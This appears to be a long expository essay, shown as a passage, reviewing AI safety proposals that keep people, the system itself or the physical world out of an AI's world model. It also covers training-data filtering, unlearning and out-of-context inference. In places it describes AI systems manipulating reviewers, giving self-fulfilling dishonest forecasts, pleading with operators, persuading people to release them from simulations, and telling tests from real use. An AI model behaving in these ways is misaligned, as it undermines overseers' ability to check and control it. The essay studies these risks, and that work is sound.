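| Plans with a model fitted to games against people | 50% | 55% | B |
| Follows a policy trained against copies of itself | 50% | 50% | Neither |
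| Follows a policy trained against people | 50% | 55% | B |

The second row is a problem for the safety argument. In Abel's definition, the chance of moving from one abstract state to another is a weighted average of the chances in the real states they represent. If that average comes from real games, the model has no state for tiredness, but tiredness still raises the predicted wins for B. The argument's conclusion remains literally true, since the planner prefers B for its wins and not for its effect on people, but people still get tired. To prevent this, a designer has to remove both tiredness and its effects on everything the model keeps.

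Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found a similar effect in experiments. Their learners were short-sighted, because the training rule counted only the reward from the current round. In one test, each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
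| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect, and the ordinary learners did. Then the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Cooperating every round earns 0 on average and defecting every round earns −0.5, so the procedure copied the cooperators, even though each learner's own training rule did not favor cooperation.

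Cooperation also appeared without selection between learners. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, again counting only the current reward. In three runs out of five, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its current move usually matched its last one, so cooperation tended to coincide with the better rewards in the bottom row of the table. This kept the estimates for the two moves close together.

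The researchers could mostly prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. The same method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further.

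The researchers built these toy environments so that the unwanted strategy would be rewarded. The results show that training can find a strategy that depends on things the learner wasn't meant to consider, but not how often this would happen in a large commercial system. These learners were also meant to ignore the future, rather than people. The mechanism is the same, though, and a company that keeps whichever version of a product earns the most is running this kind of selection process, whatever the product's internal model contains.

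### Harm that nobody planned

Even if a designer keeps every trace of people out of a system's model and training, the system still acts in a world with people in it. Suppose a warehouse robot's model contains only shelves, parcels and floor space. One route takes 40 seconds and crosses an aisle where people work. Another avoids the aisle and takes 41. The robot takes the first because its predictions leave out the harm of hitting someone, and it would do the same to save a hundredth of a second. A planner that doesn't model people can't aim at them, but it also can't take harm to them into account, so it will accept any amount of that harm for the smallest gain in something it does model.

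Designers can remove a system's reason to interfere with people without removing its knowledge of them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead have the agent calculate its rewards as if the person would stay put whatever it did. Pushing then appears to gain nothing, so the agent takes the long path. An agent with no people in its model would expect the short path to be clear and walk straight at the person.

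Even the better-informed agent can do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the thing to be protected is "stable", meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right places in the right way but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

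Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news recommender. It slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the change. Simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations altered their interests somewhat. They add that stability seems hard to prove, though a single bad outcome is enough to disprove it.

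Farquhar and colleagues' distinction between what is stable and what is easily changed by accident helps show where omission would work. Talking a guard into opening a door takes the right words, and a system that doesn't represent guards is unlikely to hit on them by chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable too, since most people already encounter influences in many directions. But a forklift can easily injure a person in its path by accident, and a factory can easily pollute a river the same way. Leaving people out of a model therefore protects much better against manipulation than against collisions or pollution.

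### Checking the plans first

One reply is that the planner doesn't need to model people if people review its plans before anyone carries them out. The warehouse manager knows who works in the aisle and can reject the 40-second route. Leaving reviewers out of the model also makes their job easier in one respect, because the planner can't design a plan to deceive people it doesn't represent. Its dangerous plans should therefore look safe only by chance. We couldn't be confident of that if the planner modeled its reviewers well.

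How well this works depends on what share of the proposed plans are harmful. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers approve every safe plan, miss 5 percent of the harmful ones, and keep asking for new plans until they approve one.

| Harmful plans among those proposed | Chance that the approved plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

The same careful reviewers are excellent in the first row and nearly useless in the last. Leaving people out of a planner's model does not prevent the situation in the last row. If every safe route through the warehouse is slightly slower than the dangerous ones, the planner will rank all the dangerous ones first. Reviewers will also miss far more than 5 percent of the dangerous plans when the plans are harder to understand than a route across a floor, such as designs for a new chemical process.

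Reviewers' decisions can also bring people back into the system's training. If developers reward the planner for approved plans, it may learn to include features that win approval for bad reasons, just as the Go policy learned the tiring move. Krueger and colleagues warn that any system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Developers can avoid this by keeping reviewers' decisions out of training, but then the system can't learn from its rejected plans.

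Finally, checking takes time. A commenter on *alignment as translation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that requiring slow operation and an undo button is realistic if an AI system has to be economically competitive. The delay is a serious problem for a system that drives a car or trades shares, because its output is useless a minute later. It's much less of a problem for bridge design, which engineers would spend months checking anyway.

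## Proposals to keep people, the machine itself or the physical world out of the model

AI safety researchers have suggested leaving people out of a system's world model, leaving out the system itself, or limiting the model to science or a simulated world. Most of these suggestions come from short essays whose authors admit that they don't know how to carry them out. Two larger research programmes keep a detailed world model and restrict something else.

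### People

Yudkowsky's version is the "behaviorist genie", where "genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. According to *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, this AI could understand materials and machines without restriction but could represent minds only with models from an approved list. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. Such a genie might predict that drivers stop at red lights without representing anything a driver believes or fears.

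The restriction would make it harder for the system to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It is also meant to prevent what Bostrom calls "mind crime". If a model of a person were detailed enough to be conscious, running or deleting it might wrong somebody. A third danger is that a system might reason in detail about a hostile superintelligence elsewhere in the universe and let that superintelligence's wishes influence it.

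Arbital describes two ways to build the genie. In the first, the system detects whenever a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved model. It would have to do this even for things that people only partly affect, such as the price of bread or the level of a dammed river. In the second, the system uses a fixed algorithm that its developers understand, and human monitors approve each new subject before the system models it. The entry acknowledges that this could require enormous vigilance if the system requested a new subject every second. That would be 86,400 requests a day, and if each took a minute to check, the project would need 180 people working eight-hour days.

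The entry also concedes that a behaviorist genie would still need most of the other safety methods and couldn't help much with research on minds or human values. Christiano raised two further objections in a comment on the Arbital page. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine that developers could more or less control an AI only until it started thinking about people. He thought losing control at that point would suggest a deep flaw in the system, which would probably cause trouble some other way.

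*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by the researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, partly answers the second objection. They argue that ordinary bugs may make the first very capable system differ from its design, so designs close to the intended one should be safe too. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the goal, a system built to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one built to satisfy human values would pursue the opposite of what people want. Similarly, a small change could make a system with an accurate model of people use that model to manipulate them. Christiano may be right that such a bug would indicate deeper problems, but a faulty system that knows little about people should still be less dangerous than one that knows a lot.

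Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI doesn't model them. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city and supports its design with figures and arguments. If it knows nothing about what impresses people, a design that looks good to them probably is good, but if it models their judgement, it may have found a design that merely looks good. They compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the course material, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

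If half of a system's designs are bad, reviewers who miss only 5 percent of the bad ones can keep them to about 5 percent of the designs they approve. But if the system can predict what the reviewers will miss, and all its bad designs are of that kind, half of the approved designs will be bad. Leaving people out of the model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers will keep changing a system until its designs satisfy them, and this favours systems whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a system that aims at approval.

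They also acknowledge the difficulties. Even if a system could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, it isn't obvious how people would use it to bring about a good future. Many tasks also involve people from the start. A transit system will have passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. People leave a lot out of their instructions, and a system with no model of people can't fill in the rest. Several of the best-known safety methods also train AI on human judgements. If people supervise and correct a system's reasoning, the system has an incentive to learn about them.

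Independent checking matters most when human judgement is the only check available, as with the transit system. A program can check a mathematical proof, so it makes little difference whether the AI knows how to impress a mathematician. The argument for leaving people out of the model is therefore strongest for the tasks that are hardest to specify without modelling them. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that their reasons are decisive. They conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should probably decide which at an early stage.

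### The machine itself

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with nothing in its world model marked as "me". He described it in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 essay that he labelled as preliminary brainstorming. The oracle would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as the next words on a web page. It might learn from the news that a research project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it wouldn't conclude that it was that project, even if it was running on that computer.

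Users who wanted a cure for cancer would ask the oracle for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The oracle might describe a university scientist who combines two therapies, which the users would then try themselves. Byrnes thought the oracle would have no reason to manipulate people or protect itself, since it wouldn't know that it existed or that its answers had any effect.

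An oracle that does know this can be dangerous even if developers reward it only for accuracy. As *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains, one way to be more accurate is to use the answers to make events more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI announces the chance, p, that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the real chance becomes

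p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Announcements of 10, 60 and 90 percent are self-fulfilling, because each makes the real chance equal to the announced one. Now suppose the newspaper grades its AI with a standard scoring rule:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²

If announcements had no effect on readers, the AI would get its best expected score by saying what it believed. The table shows what happens when they do have an effect.

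| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The best score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95 percent likely. An AI that maximised its score would therefore ruin the bank. It would also be dishonest, because it would announce 100 percent while believing 94.6 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, this kind of dishonesty is the normal case.

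Byrnes's oracle couldn't do this on purpose. To compare the rows of the table, it would have to represent its own announcement as a cause of what readers do. If it estimated a 50 percent chance from the bank's accounts, it would announce 50 percent. The announcement would reassure a few readers, which would make the forecast slightly wrong.

The oracle could still ruin the bank by accident. Suppose the newspaper asks again every week, and the oracle bases each answer on how readers are now behaving, so that last week's real chance becomes this week's forecast. A first forecast of 50 percent would fall to about 12 percent after ten more weeks, while a first forecast of 70 percent would rise to about 88 percent. A modest difference in the first answer would largely decide whether the bank survived, even though the oracle wasn't steering anyone.

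John Maxwell, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a subtler way for this to happen. Suppose an oracle predicts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. The oracle doesn't represent itself, but it has learned that another oracle is always right and that an important official will act on that oracle's predictions. It changes the other oracle's forecast in the story to match the ending. The official would then act differently, so the first oracle changes the ending, and then the forecast again. It stops when it finds a forecast that would come true because the official acted on it.

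A commenter suggested asking only about imaginary worlds without such oracles, and Maxwell agreed that this could work. Byrnes had already recommended something similar as a precaution. The method is reasonable for finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because a cure that works in a world without oracles should also work in ours. It is less useful for the newspaper, whose readers want to know what will happen at the bank once they have read the forecast.

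A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware oracle. One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* accepted that it would probably be safe, but pointed out that a predictor often does better if it knows that it affects the world, so a good enough learner would tend to find this out. Byrnes came to share this worry. A month later, in *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, he argued that a system that looks for patterns in everything would also look for them in whatever it could observe of its own processing. It might notice that its processing resembled that of the AI systems it had read about. He couldn't see how to prevent this.

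Byrnes gave the example of a system that is supposed to predict the next words of a document but writes that it is trapped in a computer chip and suffering, because it expects a sympathetic operator to change its input. Another commenter replied that ordinary training would discourage this, since it adjusts a model after each wrong word, and the words of the plea would be wrong. Byrnes agreed that training wouldn't reward the plea itself, but he thought it could still arise as a side effect of habits that usually help, such as searching for anything that might affect the upcoming data. Neither cited an experiment.

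In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, also from August 2019, Byrnes still had some hope for self-unaware designs, but by then he thought the gap was unnecessary and possibly harmful, because it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He instead proposed restricting how people train and use the oracle. They would choose all the training data in advance, stop the model from learning after training, and ask it only about worlds without advanced AI.

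Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he gave an example of the harm the gap can do. A system keeps predicting share prices while people secretly watch its expectations. They buy when it expects a price to rise, which makes the price rise, and do nothing when it expects a fall. Its predictions of rises therefore come true more often than its predictions of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls. One of his remedies is to tell the system what people saw and did, so that it can learn the real reason for the rise. This is the reverse of self-unawareness. A system that can't represent its own influence will attribute the effects to something else, and its picture of the world will be wrong.

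### Everything outside science or a simulation

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes one that he calls STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine the inside of a neural network, to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Hubinger adopts Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for keeping people out of the model, and his proposal partly answers their worry about usefulness. For example, a system that designs better batteries would be very valuable even if it didn't model the people who would buy them.

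Hubinger conceded that restricting a system to technical subjects isn't enough, because designing an AI is a technical problem and a STEM AI might design another system that does think about people. He also saw a commercial disadvantage, since nobody could use a STEM AI as a personal assistant or a manager.

Scientific material also contains information about people. Medicine and ergonomics study them, and a chemistry paper describes what the researchers did and why. Developers could restrict the training to equations and measurements, but the system would then have much less to learn from, and a clever enough one might still infer something about whoever chose the problems. A STEM AI could also cause harm by accident. If someone asks it for the strongest possible solvent, it may well suggest a poisonous one. The developers could add toxicity to the problem as a purely chemical property,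 but only if they thought of it.

Chalmers considered a more complete separation in his 2010 paper on the singularity. He suggested that people might create very intelligent systems inside simulated worlds and keep them there until it was clear whether they were safe. In a perfectly "leakproof" singularity, the systems would receive no information about our world and have no effect on it. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who could plan an escape because he knew about his masters and the outside, these systems would know about neither.

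Chalmers doubted that a fully leakproof singularity, with the systems confined to a simulation, was possible or worthwhile. He argued that the systems must affect us somehow to be useful or even interesting, so a useful simulation cannot be leakproof. At the very least we have to watch them, and what we see will influence what we do. If people also talk to systems far more intelligent than themselves, the systems may persuade people to release them.

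The trade-off depends on what people want from the simulation. To get a better battery, they have to give the simulated world our chemistry, and its inhabitants can learn a good deal about our world from that. Inhabitants of a world with an invented chemistry would learn much less, but the batteries they designed wouldn't work here. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof from a world with invented physics is still valid in ours. A simulation could also be worth watching just to see how its inhabitants treat one another, although they might behave better if they suspected they were being watched.

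The proposal also excludes the most familiar ways of making an AI, since a brain emulation would have a lifetime of memories of our world and a language model learns from text that people wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest a weaker version of Chalmers's idea, noting that an AI that learns in a computer-generated environment is much less likely to develop models of people than one that learns from human text and video. Developers would not need to make such an environment leakproof, but they would give up most of the data that made recent systems so capable.

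### Keeping the model and restricting something else

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose removing a system's goals rather than its knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that develops theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would be allowed to know all about people, computers and itself. It could work out how to fool its operators if they asked, but it would have no reason to fool them.

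Bengio founded a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea, and in mid-2026 his team there published a safety case for it, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The predictor estimates the probability that a statement y is true in a context x. It starts with a prior, P₀, and updates it on n items of data, Dₙ, so ideally its answer is

P₀(y given x and Dₙ)

This is Bayes's rule again, and calculating it exactly would take far too much computing power, so the system approximates it. The paper calls a predictor "honest" if its answers depend on the prior, the kinds of model it can consider and the data, but not on what effects those answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because it has a bad prior or too little data.

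*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes two features of the training that are meant to produce this honesty. First, the training distinguishes between "someone claimed X" and "X is true". When a company advertises a medicine as safe, the predictor has to explain why the company would say so, rather than learn to talk like it. This matters because a system that imitates people may pick up their goals along with their vocabulary. Second, the training rewards the predictor for how well its theories explain the data, and never for the consequences of its answers, a property LawZero calls "consequence invariance".

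Since a question can include a context, the editor in the newspaper example could ask for the chance of a bank run given an announcement of 10 percent, then 90 percent, and so on. A good predictor would return the middle column of the table. The predictor would represent the effect of the announcement, which Byrnes's oracle couldn't do, but the editor would decide what to print.

LawZero describes the paper's central result as a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it toward that. The paper calls its arguments "semi-formal". The result also depends on developers keeping to the conditions. A company that trained ten such predictors correctly and kept the most profitable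 one would still be selecting a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

Honest answers can also be harmful, such as a correct answer about how to make a virus more contagious. A short program can also turn an excellent predictor into an agent by using it to predict which of several actions would most probably achieve some goal, taking that action and repeating the process. LawZero proposes putting actions such as searching the web in separate code that people can audit, and adding a guardrail that withholds any answer it rates as too risky. These measures don't stop someone who has a copy of the predictor and removes the guardrail. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio accepts that even a safe method could be misused and wants strong governance alongside it.

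Bengio also acknowledges that most leading laboratories still prefer to build agents, which could bring quicker profits. He therefore proposes that a Scientist AI could supervise other companies' agents by estimating whether an action is likely to cause harm, which would make it useful even if no one gave up building agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the project this way in November 2026. But in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped that demonstrating the method would convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale this requires. LawZero started with $30 million according to TRT World, or $40 million according to Be Giant, which is very little for training a leading model.

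Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose first author is the British programme director David Dalrymple. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Nobody has to trust the AI that proposes the plans, so it can be as hard to understand as any other neural network.

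For a warehouse robot, the model might include where people walk and how quickly they can stop, and the specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone in a year. The verifier would reject a quick route through a busy aisle unless it could prove that the route met the limit. This addresses the accidents that a robot would cause if its model left people out.

The main objection is that the proof holds only if the model is accurate enough. Suppose the engineers are 99 percent sure that their warehouse model is. If they are mistaken, the proof guarantees nothing, so they can promise only that the chance of hitting someone is below about 1 percent, ten thousand times the figure in the proof. A warehouse is also one of the easier cases. Nobody has a mathematical model of how a population would react to a new medicine or a persuasive chatbot, and it would be hard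 to write down which reactions are acceptable.

Supporters can reply that people can at least check an explicit model for mistakes. An engineer could read it and notice that it assumes nobody ever climbs the shelves, which would be far harder to discover inside an ordinary neural network. AI systems could also help write and test such models. But the approach needs the model to include everything that could be harmed, so the guarantee would not cover anything that Yudkowsky or Byrnes would leave out for safety.

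## Whether ignorance can be built into a trained system

The proposals to leave people, the machine itself or the physical world out of a model assume that designers choose what a system represents. The designers of a chess program do, because they write the board and the rules into it. A language model forms its own representations while learning to predict hundreds of billions of words, and no engineer approves each representation. Developers can choose the text it learns from, or try to change the network after training.

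They also need a way to tell whether either has worked, because a model may contain information about a subject even if it doesn't answer questions about it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines models whose developers trained them to suppress certain topics. Simple methods, such as having a model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question, brought out facts that had been suppressed. None of the methods supplied information about those topics, so the facts must have come from the model.

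### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models that never learned certain facts about biological threats, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

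To build the filter, the researchers used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The strict filter removed every such document, which came to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small text classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and kept nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training.

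O'Brien and colleagues found it hard to test for ignorance, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing scores 25. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But there wasn't much knowledge to remove, since even the unfiltered model got only about half of the standard test right.

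The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing facts by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, since those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also stayed ignorant after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This result matters more for abstraction, because developers often train a model further for harmless reasons, and a gap in its knowledge would be useless if that training closed it by accident.

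The protection is modest against somebody determined to fill the gap. The 305 million tokens were only about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

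The ignorance also disappears once someone supplies the facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, filtered and unfiltered models both did well, because filtering had removed the stored facts but not the ability to understand them. A filtered model with a search engine can therefore regain the missing facts if it finds the right page. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of an unwanted subject, stopped models from using the abstract. But every defence the researchers tried failed when the model was both retrained and given the abstract.

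### What later studies of filtering found

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report a 33 percent reduction in harmful knowledge with no significant loss elsewhere. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent on a test where guessing scores 25, so the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

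Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on artificial test documents did not reliably show how well it would work as a filter. Their most accurate classifier on those documents made filtering worse when they added it as a second step, and the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. The only reliable check was to train a model on the filtered text and test it. They did not examine whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

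Filtering individual tokens can remove knowledge much more effectively than filtering whole documents. When OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, a few stray French phrases were enough to teach it some basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in unrelated subjects.

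The effect grew with the size of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend up to 5 billion parameters, and explains that a larger unfiltered model learns more of what only the specialised text can teach. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. The largest models in these studies are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

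Their filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models could, although they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This helps a developer who wants the model to decline medical questions. But it is a drawback if the aim is to keep the model from representing the subject at all, because a system that can detect a gap in its knowledge could search for the missing information.

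Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of words. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without the proteins of viruses. The larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins, while their ability to predict other protein sequences hardly changed. Retraining on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

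### Taking knowledge out afterwards

Developers could instead train a model on everything and then remove the unwanted knowledge, a process called unlearning. This has proved much less durable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes tests suggesting that existing methods mostly hide knowledge without removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation in which further training brought back more than 88 percent of what models had supposedly forgotten.

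Rathi and Radford compared unlearning with filtering the training data. After treatment with a leading unlearning method, their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models, so it seemed to know less. But it needed only about a thirteenth as much retraining to recover as the model trained without medical tokens. A likely explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability intact.

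A compromise is to decide during training where the model stores the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that a filter must either miss some dangerous text or discard some useful text. Its alternative steers what the model learns about a subject into a reserved set of parameters, which developers can erase later. What the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject tends to end up there too, so the labels needn't be perfect. *DETER* (2026) explores using the excluded text to make the finished model harder to retrain on it. Both methods require somebody to define the subject first, which is much easier for virology than for "people".

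### What a model can work out for itself

Even a filter that caught every explicit statement of a fact could fail, because the remaining text may imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. In one experiment, they trained a model on distances between five places identified only by number and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away from them. Afterwards, the model could say that "City 50337" was Paris, and it consistently beat a baseline for lucky guesses on questions about each place's country and food.

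No single document contained the answer. One exact distance puts a place somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third usually leaves one. The model combined the distances without writing out any reasoning that its developers could have read. Treutlein and colleagues stress that the ability was unreliable, particularly for complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they used to compare the two.

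Later studies have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models can use facts from their training data to draw inferences about examples they are given later. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky when asked, based on their own choices.

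If a model can deduce an omitted fact from the remaining text, the fact is still in the training data but takes more work to extract. Suppose a model initially gives an omitted fact odds of 1 to 1,000, and each remaining relevant document multiplies those odds by 1.1. By Bayes's rule, n independent documents multiply them by 1.1^n.

| Relevant documents left | Probability the model gives the fact |
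|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% |

A filter that judges documents one at a time would have little reason to remove any of these. If the original data held 1,000 of them, a filter that caught 90 percent would still leave 100, enough to make the model 93 percent sure. A real model would need more evidence, because real documents repeat one another and real models miss a lot. But a better model needs less evidence, so filtered text that keeps one model ignorant may not keep its successor ignorant.

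Some facts are much harder to infer than others. Nobody can deduce a stranger's telephone number from general knowledge. But astronomers worked out where to look for Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so deleting every mention of Neptune from a library would not hide it from a good enough reader. In the protein study, one task was to predict the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, making the filtered models larger still improved their predictions about 36 percent as much as making the unfiltered models larger did. The filtered models presumably made this gain by learning from the proteins of other organisms.

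### People

The biology filter could remove a subject by discarding about one document in twelve. No comparable filter exists for people, because people wrote nearly all the text for other people. A recipe reflects what its author expects a cook to know, and a complaint to a shop reflects what the customer hopes to get. Some idea of the writer makes the next word in either easier to predict, so ordinary training rewards a language model for representing people, even when the text isn't about them.

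Cutting off the training data at an early date can remove far more than one subject. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Its output describes a second world war as unlikely and a 2026 full of steamships and railways. Some later information still got through, however. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

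*Introducing talkie* compares the model with a twin that has the same design but learned from modern web pages. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The developers suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. Talkie was similar to its twin at basic language and arithmetic. It still learned from decades of books, newspapers and court cases, which contain plenty about how people persuade and deceive each other.

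Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably stop it from using that knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models writing as a character would use facts that the character couldn't know. They did, and asking them first to list what the character could perceive helped only if the list was right. In 39 to 93 percent of cases, six models listed speech that the character couldn't hear. The models stopped using hidden facts when the researchers replaced each event in the input that was hidden from the character with what the character would have seen. This works for particular facts in a particular task if someone already knows what to hide, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about people in training.

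### The system's own situation

Knowledge of the machine itself is the hardest to keep out, because a model can get it from many sources. Text about AI is one, but developers also train the model to answer as an assistant, tell it what it is in its instructions, and give it tools that reveal what kind of computer it is using.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far of removing talk about AI from training data, in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the training documents, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, but kept basic knowledge of AI. They gave 6.9-billion-parameter models scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action. Filtering reduced harmful choices from 45 to 31 percent. Leaving the data unfiltered and adding invented stories about well-behaved AI reduced them to 9 percent.

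The experiment measured how models behave, not whether they know what they are, and its prompts began by telling each model that it was an AI assistant. The results still suggest that developers who want better behaviour may gain more from adding good examples than from keeping models ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which appear in few documents, than for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

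The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers seven components of situational awareness. One set of its questions tests whether a model can tell if a short text comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a later benchmark that tests the same ability on 1,000 transcripts. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

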